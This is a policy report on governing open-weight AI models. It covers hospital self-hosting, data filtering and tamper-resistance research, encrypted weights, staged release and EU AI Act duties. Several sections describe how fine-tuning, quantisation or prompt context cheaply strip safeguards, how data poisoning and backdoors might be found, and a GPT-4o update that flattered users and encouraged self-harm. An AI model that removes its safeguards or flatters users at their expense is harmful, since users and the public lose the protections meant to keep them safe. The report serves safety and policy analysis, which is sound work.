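Cooley adds that an organisation hosting its own model must follow data-breach reporting rules without the help a provider's contract might have given. Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of practice for the cyber security of AI*, one organisation can hold several roles at once. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model may therefore have some of a developer's responsibilities as well as a user's.

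Cooley suggests considering a company that hosts the open model, since it may offer contractual protection, support and established security. The hospital would have to send its notes to that company. It would also need to read the contract closely, because a promise to cover copyright claims would not help with the missing allergy.

### How many open models reach production

In May 2026, the survey company SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Of the open-model users, 51% ran them in production (live use), compared with 63% of closed-model users. These groups make up about 40% and 45% of all respondents, respectively.

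Mozilla also reports what developers found difficult, from 1,411 responses:

| Difficulty | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance | 17% |
| No major difficulty | 12% |

No single obstacle dominates, and most of the common ones are tasks that the provider of a hosted model would handle. Mozilla also found that developers who had given up on open models cited cost and compliance about as often as those still using them, but complained more about operational problems.

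Like the router statistics, these figures don't separate self-hosted models from those on other companies' servers. A model counted as "in production" was not necessarily checked first.

### Whether a small organisation can do this

A doctors' practice with one part-time technician can't do everything on Oxford's list. SlashData offers a possible counterargument: if money or expertise were the barrier, large companies would do better with open models than small ones do. Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose from 54% in small businesses to 73% in large enterprises, but the rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57% at every size.

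There are other explanations. Large companies may have more staff but also stricter approval rules, which would cancel out the advantage. The rates also leave out small firms that never tried an open model because they knew they couldn't maintain one. And a small firm could reach production quickly by skipping the checks.

The practice can complete much of the list in an afternoon by using the developer's own file, recording its hash, cutting off the model's internet access and naming an owner. Hardware needn't be an obstacle. *Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* describes summarising patient records with open models, including 4-bit versions, on two consumer graphics cards.

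The main cost is doctors' time. If checking a summary against the notes takes five minutes, checking 600 takes 50 hours. The practice might manage 60 in five hours, but even if it found no serious omissions, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of summaries had one.

Sharing the work would help most here. If ten practices each reviewed 60 summaries, together they would have the full 600, provided they all ran the same file on the same engine with the same settings. They would have to agree on one setup and change it together, so each would lose some of the freedom that makes open models attractive. Each would still need to test a few of its own notes, in case its doctors write differently from those at the other practices.

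A paid supplier could maintain the setup, repeat the tests after updates and accept some of the liability. If the supplier worked on the practice's own machines, the notes could stay there. The practice would depend on a company again, but it could switch suppliers and keep the model.

Insurance would pay for some losses without preventing them. An insurer might refuse to cover a practice that kept no record like the hospital's, which would give practices a useful incentive to keep one. But insurers need past claims to set a price, and self-hosted models have little history. There is also little evidence about the models' suppliers. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026), a review for the British government, screened 14,561 academic records, found 43 that met its criteria and reported significant gaps in the literature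 on how the makers of open AI govern their work.

Oxford asks for controls in proportion to the risk, so a medical practice can do less checking if it gives the model less important work. After an afternoon of checks, it could use an open model to draft its newsletter. If it can't spare five hours to read 60 summaries, it shouldn't use one on patients' records.

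## Attempts to attach limits to released weights

A developer who wants limits to hold for every copy of a model must build them into the file of weights, because nothing else reaches everyone who downloads the model. But anyone who can read that file can also change the weights. A licence can forbid a use but not prevent it, and a user can delete a filter supplied with the model to screen requests or answers. A lasting limit must therefore be hard to remove or depend on something the user lacks, such as a decryption key.

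Training can make a limit harder to remove but cannot make it permanent. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful changes sufficiently laborious.

Developers also have to get these limits right before release. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have reversed an update this way for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote.

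### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

Developers usually add safeguards by fine-tuning a trained model to refuse certain requests. The model keeps the underlying knowledge, and further fine-tuning can make it accessible again. Filtering a subject out of the training data leaves the model with no hidden knowledge of it to recover.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons, and measured this knowledge with exam questions on harmless facts that stand in for the dangerous ones.

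The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents pass this stage. A small classifier then determines which of the rest to remove. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. This discards a lot of harmless text. In the final phase of training, the blocklist caught 9.4% of documents, but the classifier cleared nearly half of them, so the team removed only 5.0%.

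The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology. The team tested whether they still knew ordinary biology with school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genomics because these overlap too much with the filtered material. A hospital's infectious-disease department would therefore need to test such a model on infectious disease itself.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge. This matters for a hospital that fine-tunes on discharge letters, because such ordinary training can quickly undo safeguards added later.

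But the attack used only 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the models' training data, and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. At a rental price of $3 an hour per processor, that comes to about $100. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of this size may cost only tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much of an obstacle finding the right text would be. The team also drew the blocklist from the same collection of documents it used for the attack, a closer match than a developer could expect when guessing what an attacker will use.

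### When the missing information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well.

A second method, circuit breaking, did better here. It fine-tunes a finished model so that text on the unwanted subject scrambles the model's internal processing. The two methods have different weaknesses:

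| What the user does | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes on unrelated text | Holds | Fails quickly |
| Fine-tunes on the dangerous subject | Holds for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Puts the information in the prompt | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tunes and puts the information in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Models with both defences resisted more types of attack than models with only one, but they also failed when the team combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

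O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. Human experts search the web for technical answers better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues suggest the same may be true of models, which is another reason why a model's ignorance might still help. They know of no direct test of this on large models.

### Which abilities filtering can remove

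Filtering seems to work best on whole fields of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it less effective against narrower behaviours, and Casper and colleagues give toxicity and the willingness to answer harmful requests as examples. They also cite OpenAI researchers who found one attempt at filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish what they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

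Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The ability also may not come mainly from documents. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of that model's gains over GLM-5.2 to training after the shared base model was complete, and reports that its cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had trained it to find software flaws in simulated environments, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it improved even more at exploiting them. Filtering the original training text would not have prevented this later training, though it might have left the model with less knowledge to build on.

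Filtering may become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger ones, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports. This is weak evidence about the largest open models, which have over a thousand times as many weights. Larger models may also be better at working out what the filter removed. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026 by Thinking Machines, which develops open-weight models, treats this as unsettled.

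Some developers of biological models already rely on filtering their training data. Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. It is easier to decide what to leave out of a database of labelled genomes than out of billions of web pages.

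### Training a finished model to resist changes

Few developers want to retrain a large model from scratch, so researchers have also looked for ways to make a finished model harder to alter. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes less progress. Other methods try to make the model unlearn a subject altogether.

In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute judged that users could undo the safeguards then available in minutes, with only dozens of training examples. It considered filtering training data one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits that have full access to the weights. The institute had helped write *Deep Ignorance*, so it was partly assessing its own work, but it also cited research at Anthropic with similar results.

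Work published in 2026 has not overturned the judgement on tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues wrote in March that teams often report that their own defences survive thousands of examples or more, but that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) still lists durable safeguards as an open problem. It comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which has a commercial interest in releasing open models and so has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of their safeguards.

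Part of the difficulty is measuring how well safeguards resist tampering. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, with each team picking its own attacks and measures of success. It offers a common test and applies nine attacks to 21 models. Even a standard set of attacks can leave out some ways of weakening safeguards. Casper and colleagues note that pruning, merging and quantisation can also weaken them, but that researchers have mostly tested defences against fine-tuning.

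A developer can instead assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and test the model without them. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines has since done the same with its Inkling models, fine-tuning versions to comply with harmful requests. It found that these versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did. Such a test is a better measure of the risk of release than a count of refusals. A refusal count also predicts little about a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the hacking tasks in the British institute's December 2026 tests.

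### Weights that need a key

A developer can avoid the problem of readable weights by distributing encrypted ones. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI models on protected hardware, published a standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant for developers who send valuable models to customers' own machines. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how a customer's machine obtains the key:

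1. The developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that the receiving machine must meet.
2. The customer's machine starts the protected program and asks a key broker, the service that holds the key, for a challenge. The challenge works only once, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
3. The machine's processor, and its graphics processor if the conditions require it, produce a signed statement. It contains the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a temporary key for the broker's answer.
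4. The broker checks the signatures, traces their certificates to a source it trusts, and confirms that the statement is recent and that nobody has revoked the certificates.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that running program can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

If somebody changes the program so that it copies the weights to an ordinary disk, its measurement should change and the broker should refuse the key. The developer can also withdraw access later by having the broker refuse new requests, but a program that already has the key may keep running until it has to request it again. How fast the developer can shut a model down therefore depends on how often each copy must renew its permission.

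### What the public demonstration left out

Anyone can try the standard, but the public demonstration does not use protected hardware. Pogorelec reports that it runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence instead of evidence from a real chip and a placeholder for the key. The test suite's 91 checks also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. Passing them shows that the code follows its own rules, but not that a real chip would keep the weights secret.

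OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on protected servers with AMD and Intel chips. This is better evidence that the parts work together, but it comes from the company promoting the standard and doesn't show how well the system would withstand an attack.

A developer who uses the system has to trust that the chip maker designed its hardware well and kept its signing keys secret, that the broker will release keys only under the agreed conditions, and that the approved program will not leak the weights. The customer also has to trust the broker, because the model would stop if the broker mistakenly refused to release the keys.

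The worst failure would be an attacker extracting a signing key from a chip. The broker could not tell the attacker's signature from a genuine one and would send the decryption key. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and that OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. A customer who keeps the machine on its own premises has plenty of time to try one. After a single success, the attacker could publish the decrypted weights, which others could then use without a key.

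Casper and colleagues think hardware locking is useful for safety in niche applications at best, partly because few people have the specialised hardware. They also discuss homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. This would remove the need to trust a chip, but existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, and a small language model today has billions. Tse and colleagues likewise find that nobody has demonstrated key-based controls at the scale of the leading models.

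### A permission for every request

*Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes tighter control than OPAQUE, whose broker approves a running program. Models would be "open-access, monetizable and loyal" (OML), meaning that anyone could download one and run it locally, but the developer would have to approve each request for the model to give a useful answer.

For a request x, the user computes h(x), which may be a hash of the request or a set of features taken from it, and sends it to the developer. The developer combines it with a secret key k to make a permission p, and the user runs the model on the request and the permission together:

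p = σ(h(x), k)

y = M(x, p)

The answer y should be close to the unprotected model's if the permission is valid, and useless if the permission is missing, invented or copied from another request. The developer can then charge for each use or refuse it.

This arrangement forces a choice between privacy and safety. If h(x) is a hash, the developer never sees the patient's notes but can't tell a discharge summary from a request for help with a cyberattack, so it could refuse particular customers but not particular uses. If h(x) describes the request well enough to judge it, some of the patient's information leaves the hospital.

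Cheng and colleagues' security requirement is that somebody with the whole protected model and many valid permissions must still be unable to build a version that works without permissions. This is demanding because such a person could collect thousands of correct answers and try to distil them into a new model, as customers of hosted models already can. The paper argues for the idea and surveys ways of building it, so it is more a specification than proof that anyone can meet the requirement.

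### What a key takes away from the owner

A key gives the developer back some of the control that open release gives up. For a hospital used to an ordinary open model, the change would be large:

| | Ordinary open weights | Weight Custody Manifest | OML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes stay on the hospital's machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the developer receives something computed from them |
| Model works without the developer or broker | Yes | Only until it needs a key again | No |
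| Hospital can fine-tune the model | Freely | If the approved software allows it | With the developer's approval |
| Outsiders can examine the original weights | Yes | Only under the developer's conditions | No |
| Developer can stop the hospital's copy | No | Yes | Yes |

The hospital would lose much of the continuity that makes owning a model attractive. Its model could stop working if the broker went out of business or received a government order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June. A contract could require the developer to hand over the key if it closes, but that would not help during a government ban.

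Independent checks would also become harder. Comparing weights to trace a model's lineage requires readable weights, as does Microsoft's search for backdoors. A developer could let auditors run both checks inside an approved environment, but the auditors would then need the developer's cooperation, as they do with closed models. The developer could also use the key for purposes unrelated to safety, such as raising the price once the hospital depends on the model.

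A locked copy is still better for the hospital than a hosted model, because the notes no longer have to leave the building. OPAQUE's standard is meant mainly for this case, where a laboratory would otherwise keep its weights on its own servers. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, told Pogorelec that the standard "protects the model from the customer". It would not help people who want a model they can inspect and alter freely.

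Control also shifts if the hospital holds the key. If it has to run its fine-tuned weights, which may have memorised patient data, on a rented server, it could encrypt the file and release the key only to a machine that passes the hospital's checks. The hospital could then withdraw access itself, and would depend on the chip maker but not on the model's developer.

### Releasing a model in stages

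Staged release limits access before publication, while the developer still controls the only copies of the weights. Thinking Machines suggests starting with access over the internet for a small group, then opening a monitored service to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Hosted fine-tuning can be an intermediate stage, in which users train the model on their own data but the weights stay with the developer, who can monitor use and revoke access. Thinking Machines runs such a service, so it has an interest in recommending this stage.

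When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. The weights reached Hugging Face on 28 August (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI says in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that he knows of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory publicly gave safety as the reason for such a delay.

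A delay gives defenders time to fix software before attackers get the same tool. Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3. But two weeks is short, because each project has to write and test its fixes, and then everyone who uses the software has to install them. A hospital that updates its systems once a month might still have been exposed when the weights came out.

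Once the weights are public, everyone has access to whatever the developer restricted during the delay. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used GLM-5.3. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may be excessive, because Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target on ExploitBench. But K3 is a poor guide to GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4% on that benchmark in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 32.2% for K3.

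Staged release also helps only if somebody is willing to halt it. Thinking Machines hasn't yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage or how to measure whether society is ready for it. It also recognises that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare for them, but that widening access each time lets in more people who might misuse them.

Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. Developers would publish the weights of green-zone models, restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, and suspend the release of red-zone models. They would set lower limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, and judge each model by what a skilled team could make it do after modifying it. Tse and colleagues accept that moving a published model to the red zone would not recall the released weights.

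Thinking Machines justified publishing Inkling by its low marginal risk compared with existing open models, and OpenAI made a similar case for gpt-oss. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the baseline for this comparison changes as new models are released. If each of ten releases is 5% more dangerous than the one before, the last is 63% more dangerous than the starting point (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), even though each step looked small. A fixed limit would prevent this drift, but somebody would have to set it, and developers now make these decisions alone. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. A developer that delays a release may lose users to its competitors.

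Staged release makes the hospital wait for the model, but unlike a permanent lock, it leaves the hospital with a copy as independent as any other once the weights are out. Casper and colleagues suggest that hardware locking could itself be a stage. A developer could distribute encrypted weights first, watch for problems and publish the key later. The hospital could start testing the locked copy, but it should keep its old model until the key is public, because the developer might not publish it.

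## The EU AI Act and models that others modify

Developers choose whether to filter their training data or delay a release, but the European Union's AI Act imposes some duties on them. It has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, which are the products people build from models.

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and others can build it into many products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion weights on a large dataset takes roughly that many operations, so the Act covers almost any open language model a hospital would consider.

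### Who counts as the provider

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider under the Act as a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. A deployer is one that uses an AI system in its work. The Act does not use the term for those who use a model alone, because weights do nothing until software runs them as part of a system.

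Suppose the hospital is in Lyon and runs a model that strangers have fine-tuned and quantised. The people in the chain would probably have these roles:

| Who | Role under the Act | What the Act requires of them |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Depends on the licence and the model's power |
| Person who fine-tuned it a little | Usually none | Nothing as a model provider |
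| Person who quantised it | Usually none | Nothing as a model provider |
| Hospital | Provider and deployer of an AI system | Support for staff training, and much more if the use is high-risk |

The hospital is a provider as well as a deployer because it assembled the system itself and put it into service under its own name. Hugging Face hosts the weights but has no obvious role under the Act, which defines a distributor as someone who supplies systems, not models. Hobbyists who upload models may also fall outside the rules, because they make a model available on the market only if they supply it "in the course of a commercial activity".

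Software that sorts emergency patients is a high-risk use under the Act, though producing summaries that a doctor checks may not be. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its model's supplier that specifies what information and technical help the supplier will give. The Act exempts publishers of open-source tools and components from this requirement, but not publishers of general-purpose models. A hospital that downloads a model from Hugging Face gets a licence without any contact with the developer, and it is unclear whether that licence would count as the written agreement. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added fines for breaking the written-agreement rule, which doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

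### What open-source developers still have to do

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the main duties of model providers and the exemption for open-source ones. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The Commission adds that the developer can't charge for the model. A licence that forbids certain uses, like the ones Xu and colleagues traced through Hugging Face, may not meet the licence requirement.

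| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Free and open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for those who build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
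| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The copyright policy must explain how the developer identifies and respects rights holders' decisions to opt their work out of training. The summary of training content must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the Commission's template. The summary can describe a dataset without listing its documents, so it would not reveal 250 poisoned documents.

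Mozilla found no account of the training data in any of the sixteen open releases it examined. This doesn't prove that the developers broke the law, because the Open Source Initiative's standard goes beyond the summary that the law requires. Providers of models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so a hospital running Meta's Llama 3.1, which was released in 2024, may have to wait for the model's summary.

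The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models support research and innovation and are already transparent. This is only partly convincing, because the hospital can inspect the weights but can't learn a model's known limitations from them. Other providers must disclose those limitations to anyone building on their models.

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as a risk that arises from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models and that could spread widely through the products built on them. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A model with 70 billion weights would exceed this threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities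 or impact are equivalent.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 104*, from the Act's preamble, describes the open-source exceptions as exceptions to transparency requirements. Publishing the weights may do some of the work of a technical document, but it doesn't make a powerful model less dangerous. It also stops the developer from correcting every copy later, which is a reason to require more testing before release.

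A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of computation used to train it, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

All providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. CFG notes that the code recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to users.

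### The one-third rule

Someone who modifies a model legally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission presumes a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

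The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute, from the hardware or from the model's architecture. A common formula for the second is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The six consists of about two operations per weight to process each token and four to work out how the weight should change.

Take a base model whose training used 3 × 10^24 operations, which is about what a model with 70 billion weights needs for 7 trillion tokens. The threshold is a third of that, or 10^24. If a company fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens, it uses

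6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

This is about 0.04% of the threshold. The company would have to train on roughly 2.4 trillion tokens, far more than a hospital's discharge letters contain, before the Commission presumed that it had become a provider.

A few companies exceed the threshold. Cursor's vice president said that a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from its base, Kimi K2.5. Cursor therefore used three times as much computing as went into the base, which is nine times the threshold. Selling an application with the model inside counts as placing the model on the market, so Cursor would presumably be a provider in the EU.

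A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data, and isn't responsible for the whole model. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Any further training by the developer counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much computing it takes.

The modifier often doesn't know how much computing went into the original model because the developer never published the figure. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for the rest. In the example, this would lower the threshold from 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22, so the company would become liable after 80 billion tokens, about thirty times sooner than if the developer had published the figure.

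### What the threshold misses

The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. O'Brien and colleagues restored dangerous knowledge to their filtered models with less than 0.06% of the original number of training tokens. Merging two models or quantising one may involve no training, yet Kadadekar found that some quantised models refused far fewer harmful requests. Someone who removes a model's refusals, or trains it to halve drug doses on one ward, would stay far below the computing threshold.

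The presumption is only part of the test, at least on paper. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission assesses significant changes case by case. Stripping the refusals from a very capable model might count as changing its systemic risk, but halving the doses would leave the model as general and capable as before. The Commission's FAQ is more categorical, stating that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the computing. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

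The rule has other odd results. Somebody who modifies the model in the example using 9 × 10^23 operations is presumed not to be a provider, even though somebody who trains a model from scratch with 2 × 10^23 normally is one. And if ten people in turn each modify a model using 30% of the computing that originally trained it, their modifications together use three times the original amount, but no one person has crossed the threshold.

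The Commission set the threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models without heavy regulation. That aim is reasonable, because Hugging Face holds over a million derivative models and no regulator could supervise all their makers. But the threshold also exempts most developers from documenting what they changed and what data they used. Such a note might take only half a page, and it is what the hospital would most like to have from the strangers who fine-tuned and quantised its model.

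Under the Omnibus, the Act has since 2 December 2026 prohibited certain systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such material without "significant technical modification". It applies regardless of how much computing was used, so somebody who removed the safeguards from an image generator and published the resulting system could break it even if the change used too little computing to trigger the one-third rule. According to the preamble, what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends partly on how the developer released the system, for example as open source.

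### What Apertus lets an outsider check

The most complete disclosure goes well beyond what the Act requires. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data.

Apertus was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so training the larger version took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is below the threshold for systemic risk, and an open-source developer outside the EU could have released a model of this size with only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

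An outsider who has the training data can check what a summary leaves open. A novelist can search for her books, a publisher can see whether the developers respected its opt-out, and a researcher can look for benchmark questions that would have inflated the model's scores. At about four bytes per token, the text takes up about 60 terabytes, which a program reading one gigabyte per second could search in about 17 hours.

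Somebody looking for a backdoor could search for strange strings that recur in unrelated documents. This would probably have caught Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, because each contained the same trigger followed by gibberish. It would be less likely to catch poisoned text that reads like an ordinary web page.

Searching the data also can't prove that the published weights were trained on it, because the developers could have added a few documents and left them out of the release. The direct way to check is to repeat the training. If a graphics processor performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, retraining the larger version would take about 4.4 million processor-hours and cost $13 million. Rounding differences would probably prevent the result from matching bit for bit, so the verifier would have to decide how much difference to accept, as with quantised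 files.

Apertus's developers also published checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. A verifier can start from one checkpoint, repeat the training that followed and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating 1% of the run would cost about $130,000, and a dishonest developer might still have added the poisoned text during the other 99%.

Some questions about a model can be answered only by training another one, even if everybody is honest. To find out whether one source of text made the model biased, a researcher would have to train a version without it. Retraining the 8-billion-parameter version would cost about $1.5 million, and much smaller models could give a cheaper but less certain answer. Researchers can't do any of this if the developer publishes only a summary of the training data.

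### What the Commission can enforce in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the timetable for general-purpose models alone.

| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Compliance for models already on the market by August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
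| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on the sexual-image systems described above | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay gives hospitals more time but may encourage them to keep old systems. If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules start, the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore avoid the rules for a while by not updating its model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, presumably including those in many public hospitals.

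The European Commission now has most of the powers it needs over models. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out how it can evaluate them. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, and this access can match or exceed that of the provider's own staff. It can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. These powers add less for an open-weight model, since anyone can download the weights, and the Commission would mainly need the provider's internal records.

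The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must do so within five years of the breach, after giving the provider at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

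A French authority would oversee the hospital's system, while the Commission would oversee the model inside it. The Commission oversees systems whose maker also made the underlying model, and those in very large online platforms and search engines. Because the hospital built its system on somebody else's model, it can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report a developer who has broken the rules.

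### Recalling a file

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means stopping its supply, and recalling it means getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Suppose the Commission applied the same meanings to an open-weight model from a developer in Paris. The developer could comply with a withdrawal by deleting the model from Hugging Face, though other people's copies might remain there under other names. To comply with a recall, it would have to disable the hospital's copy, which it can't do. It could publish a warning with the hashes of the affected files, but Article 93 applies to providers and doesn't oblige the hospital to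 act on the warning.

French authorities could order the hospital to stop using its system if the system broke the Act, but they would have to know about it. Authorities in the other member states would have to find the users in their own countries. A user who had fine-tuned and renamed the model might not realise that the order concerned them.

The power is therefore most useful before publication. The duty to notify the Commission can apply while a very large model is still in training, so the Commission may have time to evaluate the model and keep it off the market. It could also use a delay like the two weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The Act gives the Commission no similar warning about smaller models.

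### Providers outside the EU

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Enforcing it is harder when the provider has no office, staff or money in the EU. The Commission could fine a developer in Hangzhou, but it would probably need help from Chinese courts to collect.

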